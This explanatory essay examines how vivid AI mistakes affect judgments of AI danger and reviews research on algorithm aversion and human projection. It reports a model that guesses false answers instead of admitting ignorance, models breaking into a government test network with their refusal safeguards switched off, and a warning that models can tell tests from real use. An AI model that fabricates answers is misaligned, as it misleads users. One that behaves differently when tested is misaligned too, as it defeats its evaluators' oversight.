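# Vivid AI mistakes and judgments of dangerous capability

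## Capability, reliability and danger

AI models make mistakes that look absurd to people, such as miscounting the objects in a photograph or stating an invented fact with complete confidence. These vivid mistakes are easy to notice, remember and retell, usually because almost no person would make them. Some of the same models also do expert work in mathematics, programming and computer security, and some of that work could help someone cause serious harm. People who see the mistakes judge how capable AI is, and from that, how dangerous it is. Whether those judgments follow from what people saw depends partly on psychology and partly on what the models can do.

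### One model, two results

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, did badly on one measure and extremely well on another within about two weeks. The bad result came from a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that when the model, at its highest effort setting, could not answer a question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of admitting that it did not know.

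*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The test's main score penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that without a penalty, a model does best by attempting every question, and the companies that train it do best by training it to do so.

The 59% is the share of false answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Of the other 400, a 59% rate would mean 236 false answers and 164 admissions of ignorance, so about a quarter of all the questions would get a false answer. Among its rivals, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra often made up an answer when it lacked the right one.

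Such rates also depend heavily on who measures them and how. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, first gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and then, about three hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%, so these figures almost certainly measure different things.

On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says both models succeeded in every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

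The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, which contained a weak path for models to find, it had no deliberate way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's office, management and research systems were separate from one another, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and administrators had a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login to the company's systems. AISI told it only to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows computers there.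 The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, so the result does not describe what a member of the public could get from it.
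- Automated protection ran on the machines, but nobody, human or AI, was watching for an intruder or responding to one.
- An error in the router's configuration let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected systems without first taking over the outer machines.
- One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the updates of the most recent months.

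The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. AISI listed these limits, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

The two measures did not move together from one version to the next. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate of guessing rose from 51% to 59%, though the firm may have changed the test slightly in between, while the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell from $429 to $168. Judged by guessing alone, the newer model would have seemed a little worse. The pattern was different for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which guessed on 92% of the questions it could not answer correctly and never got into the network. Three models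 are too few to establish a rule, but they are enough to show that one measure cannot simply be inferred from the other.

Users noticed something similar in daily work. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it describes the same uneven profile, with strengths and weaknesses that differ from the pattern in people.

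### What the terms mean

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds in ordinary use, across repeated runs and small changes to the task. In an earlier AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on the institute's figures. Both versions were capable of the attack, but neither was reliable by the standards a company would apply to software it buys.

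A model's reliability depends on the task, so no single figure can describe it. GPT-6.2 Astra was entirely reliable at getting into Zero Energy, which is very hard, but it often failed to say "I don't know" when it should have, which most people would call easy.

The serious effort in the definition of capability is called elicitation. It covers the tools, prompts, attempts and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. AISI noted that a bigger budget or better supporting software might improve its results, meaning that its elicitation had probably not reached the model's limit. Success under poor elicitation still proves the capability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough or tried the wrong thing.

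Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra give rather different impressions of the model, which shows how much can depend on the test. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In AISI's test, however, the same model got through a network with strong controls in all 11 of its completed runs. The findings may well be compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's network had the router error.

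A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause or help cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding work on pathogens. Developers set thresholds for such abilities. A model can meet OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, called "Critical", in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI said that its own results supported the rating. The threshold has no condition about easy tasks, so a model that often invents facts could still meet it.

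A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test, run by a developer or an outside body, of whether a model has such an ability. Zero Energy is one example. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test's purpose is to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route of attack that nobody planted. Developers also run their own evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has separate sections on biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that tests could fail to detect a dangerous capability before release because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

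Judging whether a capability is dangerous also requires a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and what AI contributes. For example, a criminal gang with little technical skill might get hold of a model without safeguards, use it to enter a company's network, copy the customer records and demand a ransom. Zero Energy is directly relevant to whether the gang could enter the network. Nobody was on watch in Zero Energy, so it is much less relevant to whether the gang would go unnoticed. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra are more useful for that question. The model averaged 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 100% on simulated network attacks.

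Different threat models require different evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In this threat model, a person does the work and the model advises, so the relevant evidence is how much further a novice gets with the model than without it. AISI did not measure this kind of help to a human attacker.

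### Best, typical and worst performance

A model's results vary when it attempts the same task many times, so its best, typical and worst performances differ. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run, with as many runs faster as slower, took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Constantin's headline used the five-hour figure. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell whether it describes the best run or a typical one.

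Whether a model's best, typical or worst output matters most depends on what is at stake. An attacker who can easily try again after a failure without getting caught cares mostly about the best output. An office that uses a model to draft letters cares about the typical one. A hospital that lets a model suggest doses has to care about the worst, since one bad answer in a thousand can kill somebody. The effect of the number of attempts on the odds can be calculated, and whether it helps or hinders the attacker depends on the threat model.

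People outside the laboratories rarely see the full range of a model's performance. Their own use shows them how it typically performs, but the examples they see from others tend to be extreme, because companies announcing products pick their best results and people sharing funny screenshots pick the worst. A vivid mistake is therefore poor evidence of how a model usually performs and even weaker evidence of what it can do under strong elicitation, though it may be quite good evidence of how badly the model can fail.

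### Two opposite conclusions

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same mistake. If a model cannot count the objects in a picture, some may conclude that it is too stupid to be dangerous, and so could not bring down a bank, while others may conclude that it is too unreliable for a bank to use safely.

"Too stupid to be dangerous" and "too unreliable to be safe" concern different dangers. The first is a claim about capability, meaning what someone could accomplish with the model or what the model could accomplish by itself. The second is about the harm a model does by failing at a job that people gave it in good faith. Bengio and colleagues separate these dangers in their classification, which puts cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use and reliability problems under malfunctions. The separation is imperfect, because malfunctions also include loss of control, meaning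 cases in which an AI system escapes human direction, and a model would need considerable ability to cause much harm that way.

A person can consistently accept one conclusion and reject the other. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is a decent reason not to rely on it for facts without checking, while its record on Zero Energy is a strong reason to doubt that it is too stupid to be dangerous. The first conclusion also follows more directly from the evidence. Someone who distrusts a model's facts after seeing it invent one is expecting more of the same kind of failure. Concluding that the model could not break into a network requires the further assumption that the two abilities go together, as they might in a person. The conclusion that a model is "too unreliable to be safe" can also go too far, since a model that fails at trivia may still check invoices reliably.

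### When a change of belief is a distortion

Seeing a mistake should change some beliefs, such as the belief that GPT-6.2 Astra never invents facts. Distortion occurs when a belief changes more than the evidence warrants. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that some model could break into a network like Zero Energy, sees the model invent a quotation, and lowers the estimate to 10%. If models that can break in invent quotations about as often as models that cannot, the estimate should have stayed near 50%, and the whole drop is distortion. If models that can break in invent quotations much less often, some of the drop is justified, perhaps most of it.

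The reader can also judge a model's ability correctly but misjudge the danger. For example, they may recognize that a model can break into networks but forget about safeguards and defenders, or assume that these always work.

Impressive results can distort beliefs too. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) responded to the AISI tests by warning that the progress of the most advanced models changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. The tests support that warning, but not the belief that anyone can now break into any company for $168. That belief leaves out the missing defenders, the router error and the fact that AISI had switched the safeguards off.

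## How seeing an algorithm err changes trust in it

Well before today's chatbots existed, psychologists were measuring how people react to mistakes by machines, mostly statistical formulas that make forecasts. Their best-known finding is algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments on this tendency, with 2,367 participants in total.

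### Five forecasting experiments

In three of the experiments, participants acted as a business school's admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states by the number of airline passengers who departed from each in 2011, using facts such as a state's population rank and its number of major airports. A statistical model also predicted these outcomes, and participants knew it was given the same facts.

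Dietvorst and colleagues gave most participants 10 or 15 unpaid practice cases and showed them the right answer after each. Some made forecasts and saw their own errors, some saw only the algorithm's forecasts and errors, and some saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's would determine their bonus. In the first admissions experiment, for example, the choice applied to all ten new cases, and participants earned $1 each time the chosen forecast was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

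Two experiments used a different design. In one, everybody saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the bonus rule instead. In the other, the human alternative was a stranger who had taken part earlier, which let the researchers check that people were not simply favoring their own opinions.

The algorithm was the better bet every time. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the algorithm's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. The biggest experiment used the airline task, and *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of its data, gives the choices of all 1,036 participants:

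| What participants saw first | Participants | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 145 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 157 (60%) |
| The algorithm's forecasts | 253 | 111 (44%) |
| Both | 255 | 106 (42%) |

Overall, 57% of those who had not seen the algorithm at work chose it, against 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors did not reliably change people's choices. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the algorithm do better than they did. Most surprisingly, even these people chose the algorithm less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment that difference could easily have been chance.

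Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first admissions experiment, average confidence in the algorithm was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only its forecasts. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only their own, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same asymmetry in most of the other comparisons, and concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person for the same mistake. The algorithm's mistakes were actually smaller on average, which makes the asymmetry harder to defend.

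Still, some of the lost confidence was justified. In the largest experiment, the control group expected the algorithm to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. Seeing the algorithm err therefore made this estimate more accurate, though it was still too high. Participants' expectations of their own performance also fell, from about 17 states to 8 among those who had seen only their own forecasts, when the true figure was about 2.

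After seeing the algorithm perform, participants were on average about as confident in it as in the human forecaster, yet most made the costly choice to bet on the human. They seem to have wanted the algorithm to be clearly better before they would use it.

### Before anyone has seen a mistake

In the control group of the largest of these experiments, a small majority chose the algorithm, although readers have often taken the experiments to show that people dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied people who, like that control group, get advice without knowing how accurate the adviser has been.

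In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way toward advice from other people. Somebody who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after the algorithm's advice and to 149 after the same advice from other people. People also preferred the algorithm's advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. But when 119 researchers predicted the outcome of the attraction experiment, they expected, on average,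 that people would give more weight to human advice.

Logg and colleagues also used the airline task from the earlier studies. When participants had no record of past performance, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be excessive trust in oneself. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

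The two sets of results are fairly consistent with each other. People often start out willing to rely on an algorithm, sometimes with unrealistic hopes for it, and seeing it err makes them less willing.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

How much trust people withdraw from an algorithm after an error depends on how bad the error was and on what they expected of a person. In the experiments of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), participants chose between an AI forecaster and a human one after learning about a previous error. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants abandoned the AI when its error was larger than the one they expected from a human, but not when both had made an error of the same size. The paper treats this as a fairly rational comparison of two forecasters, which conflicts with the idea that people hold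 the same mistake against an algorithm more than against a person. The difference may come from how people learned of the errors, since a single stated figure is easier to compare than fifteen practice cases.

In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that participants avoided an algorithm more after mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently identify as mistakes than after ones that were equally wrong but harder to spot. This held for both a forecasting model and a large language model doing a reasoning task. Participants reacted in much the same way to another person's blatant mistakes. In a direct replication of an influential earlier study, the researchers found that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too. Of these experiments, theirs come closest to the vivid mistakes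 of chatbots, and they suggest that people react partly to the kind of mistake, whoever makes it. An algorithm may still be at a disadvantage, because participants in the 2015 experiments believed that algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes.

According to *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a large error soon after people start using an algorithm substantially reduces their reliance on it for a long time, while a late error has a smaller, temporary effect. A person whose first question to a chatbot gets an absurd answer may therefore react more strongly than a daily user who sees the same answer.

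Some evidence suggests that people who use an algorithm repeatedly react less to its mistakes than to their own. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* describes an analysis of 221,000 insulin-dose decisions in which patients could follow an algorithm or their own judgment. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but their own mistakes increased their use of it by more. In a laboratory experiment, people's reactions to mistakes favoured humans when they made a single decision, as in the 2015 experiments, and favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. Patients who manage their own insulin have a lot of practice and a lot at stake, so they may not react like someone who has seen one funny screenshot of an AI mistake.

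A little control over the output can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict high school students' results on a maths test and told them that the algorithm was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could use its forecasts only unchanged, 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could adjust by 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by fewer than 5 on average, and they made better predictions than the group that could not adjust or overrule any forecasts. A later experiment found that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

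*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, such as giving people control, and found a modest average benefit (an effect size of 0.23). Chatbot users have this kind of control by default, since they can edit or ignore what the chatbot writes. That may be one reason people keep using chatbots they have seen invent facts.

### The average across many studies

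Several recent reviews have combined experiments on whether people prefer AI or humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average of d = −0.21. Here d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and a negative d means a less favourable response to AI. This effect is small. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person who dealt with a human would give a better rating than a random person who dealt with an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Zehnle and colleagues add that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often comes from the way researchers study it.

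Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) also found that customers respond somewhat less favourably to AI on average, across 468 effect sizes and 82,751 participants. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that the average combines two opposite patterns. People prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, with an average effect of −0.50.

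These averages compare how people respond to AI with how they respond to humans, whether or not they have just seen the AI fail. They don't measure how much trust drops after a mistake, and the individual experiments are still the best evidence for that.

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), the most direct recent test of that kind, found little sign of a special penalty for AI. The researchers showed 900 people identical sequences of eight successes and failures, attributed to a language model predicting share prices, a human predicting them, or dice. Participants then said whether they would count on the next result being a success. A mostly successful record, compared with a mostly failed one, raised the share who did so by 56 percentage points for AI, 61 for humans and 30 for dice. If people learned more from an AI's failures than from a person's, the figure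 for AI should have been the highest. However, participants only read that the AI had failed and did not see it give an absurd answer.

### From one failing system to another

All of these experiments concern trust in the algorithm that made the mistake, but seeing one chatbot fail may also change what people think of AI as a whole. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. They found that people generalize one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalize one person's failure to other people, an effect they call algorithmic transference.

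In one of the main studies, 502 participants read that between 35 and 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations in the United States are inaccurate, so that they all had the same starting point. They then read that Michigan had used either an algorithm or a person to calculate benefits, and that most of the calculations were wrong. They rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for a different state, Arkansas, was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

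The participants also rated how similar such algorithms, or such people, were to one another. They gave algorithms 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46, and this gap statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected failure. Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a well-known tendency to see outsiders as more alike than members of one's own group. Ignorance of the technology seems a weaker explanation, because the effect did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge, and it appeared in another study whose participants all worked or had trained in computing and technology.

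To test this explanation, the team told some participants in a further study that the states' algorithms have very little in common and are trained by different contractors. Ratings for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The effect also disappeared in a study where a human made the final decision with the algorithm's help.

In the main study, every group that rated the Arkansas algorithm had first read about a failure. Some of the gap could therefore come from a general expectation that algorithms do this job badly, although the experiment with different contractors makes it less likely that this expectation explains the whole gap.

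Whether such generalizing is a mistake depends on how similar the systems are. Two products built on the same language model probably share many weaknesses, so a failure in one is decent evidence about the other. Generalizing from one generation of models to the next can be badly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the simulated company network described in the previous section, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did.

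### From reliance to danger

The experiments measured things such as whose forecasts people would bet on, how far they moved towards advice, and how likely they thought another wrong calculation was. These measure how willing people are to rely on a tool, or how well they expect it to do an ordinary job. None of the experiments measured what people thought the algorithm could do at its best, or whether they thought it could help cause large-scale harm.

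Suppose a man sees a chatbot miscount the apples in a photograph and concludes that AI could not help anyone break into a bank's network. The experiments make it plausible that he will stop trusting that chatbot, and perhaps others, to count. But his conclusion also requires him to expect less of AI at quite different work, such as finding flaws in software. Neither Dietvorst and colleagues nor Longoni and colleagues tested whether a failure at one task lowers people's expectations for an unrelated one. Dietvorst and colleagues asked about the same task throughout, and Longoni and colleagues changed the system but kept the task nearly the same.

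He must lower his estimate of the chatbot's best performance as well as its typical performance. The two hardly differed for the forecasting algorithms of 2015. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, so its average error over many cases describes nearly everything it can do. Results about trust in formulas are therefore weak evidence of how people judge a language model, whose capability and reliability can differ greatly.

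Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on how they think it compares with the alternative, usually their own judgment. Someone can stop using an algorithm because they think they can do slightly better themselves, or because they think the two are equally good and choose the human, as many participants did in 2015. An AI's ability to break into a network does not depend on whether a user would rather do the work alone. Use can therefore fall by more than people's estimate of the machine's ability, which in some cases may not fall at all.

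Finally, the man has to assume that less ability means less danger, and many people may not. Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, found that consumers believe AI makes fewer errors than humans in total but is more likely to make a severe one. Someone who believes this could take an absurd mistake as a reason to use AI less and fear it more. They might stop using a chatbot because they think it is too unreliable to be safe, but someone who thinks it is too stupid to be dangerous might stop too, and an experiment that records only their choice would not distinguish them.

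## Why mistakes on easy tasks weigh more

Among people, failing an easy task is usually stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. A maths teacher who cannot add 7 and 5 probably cannot solve a differential equation either, but one who gets the differential equation wrong may still be excellent. Someone who judges AI the same way will lose more confidence in a chatbot that miscounts apples than in one that fails a hard task. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI. They built a formal model of it and tested it in three experiments.

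### A model of ability and difficulty

In the model, an observer wants to predict whether a solver, a person or an AI, will succeed at a task. The observer sums up the solver in one number, ability (θ), and the task in another, difficulty (δ). The observer knows each task's difficulty but has to infer the solver's ability from results. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

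A further condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property, governs how much the observer learns from each result. Take a higher ability θ′ and a lower one θ, and a harder task δ′ and an easier one δ. The condition is that

p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)

and

(1 − p(θ′, δ′)) / (1 − p(θ, δ′)) ≥ (1 − p(θ′, δ)) / (1 − p(θ, δ))

The upper line compares how often strong and weak solvers succeed, and the lower line compares how often they fail. The paper prints the lower line with ≤, but its conclusion about easy failures requires ≥. Some invented numbers make the meaning clearer:

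| Chance of success | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong solver | 99% | 60% |
| Weak solver | 80% | 10% |

The strong solver is six times as likely as the weak one to pass the hard task, but only about 1.2 times as likely to pass the easy one. Passing the hard task is therefore good evidence of strength, while passing the easy one is hardly any evidence. The weak solver is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy task (20% against 1%), but only a little over twice as likely to fail the hard one (90% against 40%). Failing the easy task is therefore much stronger evidence of weakness than failing the hard one.

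Test designers use models like this to estimate students' ability from exam results. Dreyfuss and Raux apply the condition only to tasks that able solvers have a real chance of passing. They would reverse the inequalities for tasks so hard that even the most able solvers always fail.

So far the model would suit a person as well as an AI. Projection enters because people know roughly what other people find hard, but have only a vague idea of which tasks an AI will fail. The model treats the difficulty they perceive as a mixture:

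perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, between 0 and 1. Suppose 10% of people fail a task and a particular AI fails it 50% of the time. An observer with λ = 0.8 perceives a difficulty of 18%, so when the AI fails, the observer thinks it failed at something fairly easy and lowers their estimate of its ability. In the model, λ is larger when observers have less information about the AI, because they then rely more on what they know about people.

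Like projection, treating ability as a single number can mislead the observer, because it implies that a solver who beats another at one task will do at least as well at every other task. An AI that is excellent at finding flaws in software but poor at counting does not fit on such a scale. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that researchers have largely left open whether AI systems have a consistent ranking of this sort.

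### Predicting results in school mathematics

For their first experiment, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They gave the questions to adults and defined each question's difficulty as the share who got it wrong. They also gave the questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly, and its error rate was roughly the same whether people found the questions easy or hard.

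GPT-3.5 was superseded long ago, so these results don't show which questions a current model would fail. Even in 2023, the pattern varied between models. GPT-4 and Google's Bard did slightly worse on questions that people found hard, although difficulty explained only about 1% of the variation in GPT-4's results and 2% in Bard's. The relevant finding here is about how people form expectations of an AI whose failures don't follow the human pattern.

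In the experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results, and a comparison group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT (or the person) had answered each one correctly. Accurate estimates earned a bonus. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group was told about the other.

Participants expected ChatGPT to succeed about 90% of the time on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Its actual success rate was roughly the same across difficulty levels, so they overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a question, participants' expectations fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person. The smaller drop for ChatGPT may only mean that participants thought machines were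 better at maths, because those most optimistic about people showed a similar drop. Participants' estimates explained 39% of the variation in people's results and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's.

People who expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do could therefore underestimate a dangerous capability before they have seen AI make any mistakes. Breaking into a well-defended network is hard for almost everyone, so they will assume it is hard for AI too.

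The researchers then tested how one result changes expectations. They asked 809 participants to estimate ChatGPT's chance of passing a hard question, told them whether it had passed or failed a different question, and asked them to estimate again. As the model predicts, an easy failure lowered expectations more than a hard failure did, though by a modest 5 percentage points or so, and a hard success raised them an estimated 13 points more than an easy success did. When participants were judging a person, the extra drop after an easy failure was about twice as large. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may have considered an easy question less relevant when predicting a hard one.

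People seem to project their own choices onto AI, as well as their sense of what is difficult. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), they project these choices onto generative AI about as strongly as onto other people, but predict the AI's choices less accurately.

### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Someone who ranks solvers by a single ability sees no reason to divide work between people and AI. If the AI does better than people at one kind of task, they conclude that it has more ability and must do better at the other kind too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a person who fully projects will never settle on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would work best. Such a person can always settle on not using AI at all, because they would then never see a result that changes their mind.

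To test this, the researchers assembled two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easier "blue" problems and 23% of the harder "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour. The best choice was people for blue and the AI for green, which would give an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would give 13.2, so this mistake lowered the score only slightly and may have been hard to notice.

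The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. Fifty-nine participants saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw a "black box", with no reference to anything human. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%.

These figures come from a second, smaller sample of 117 people. The registered plan for Raux (2024), *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, proposed 300 to 320 participants and predicted that the human-like version would lead to more use of AI for everything and fewer best choices. The first sample, of 309 people, supported only the prediction about using AI for everything. The researchers concluded that many participants had misjudged which colour of problem was harder, so they repeated the experiment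 and told people that blue problems were at grade school level and green ones at high school level. The black box reduced over-adoption in both samples but improved choices only in the second. It also lowered participants' initial confidence in the AI, but this accounted for only part of the effect.

Over-adoption is the opposite of dismissing AI. Raux also outlined an experiment on the opposite effect, to be run if time and money allowed, which would test whether projection makes people reject AI for every kind of task. That experiment would have been more relevant to the conclusion that a model is "too stupid to be dangerous", but it is not among the three in the 2025 paper.

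### Equally useless answers

The third experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot on ParentData.org, a website with advice on pregnancy and young children. Dewey matches each user's question to one in a stock of prepared questions and shows an answer that people have already checked. When the match is wrong, the user gets a good answer to a different question. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat and one about the best brand of baby food are equally useless, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake, while almost nobody would make the second.

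Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges like this. The users in each pair wanted to know the same thing. Other parents rated the two answers as equally useless, but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers came from the more reasonable misunderstandings for 451 of these parents and from the less reasonable ones for the other 454.

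Unreasonable answers reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did. At the end, everyone could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable answers, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. In the following three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. These were about 6 and 15 people, too few to estimate the effect on use well.

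Of the three experiments, this one used mistakes most like the vivid ones people share online. It also kept the practical consequences of the mistakes the same, so participants were reacting to how strange the answers were.

It is less clear whether they were wrong to react this way. The researchers argue that a strange mismatch is not especially informative about Dewey, because it measures similarity between texts differently from a person, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. They point out that someone who knows little about an AI may reasonably start from what they know about people, and may learn faster than someone who judges every task separately. This misleads them less if the AI tends to fail at the tasks people find hard.

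### From one subject to another

These experiments stayed within one subject, either maths or parenting. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount apples and concludes that it could not break into a bank's network is generalizing much further. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied generalizations across subjects in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, which earlier experiments on algorithm aversion had not done. They collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change their estimate.

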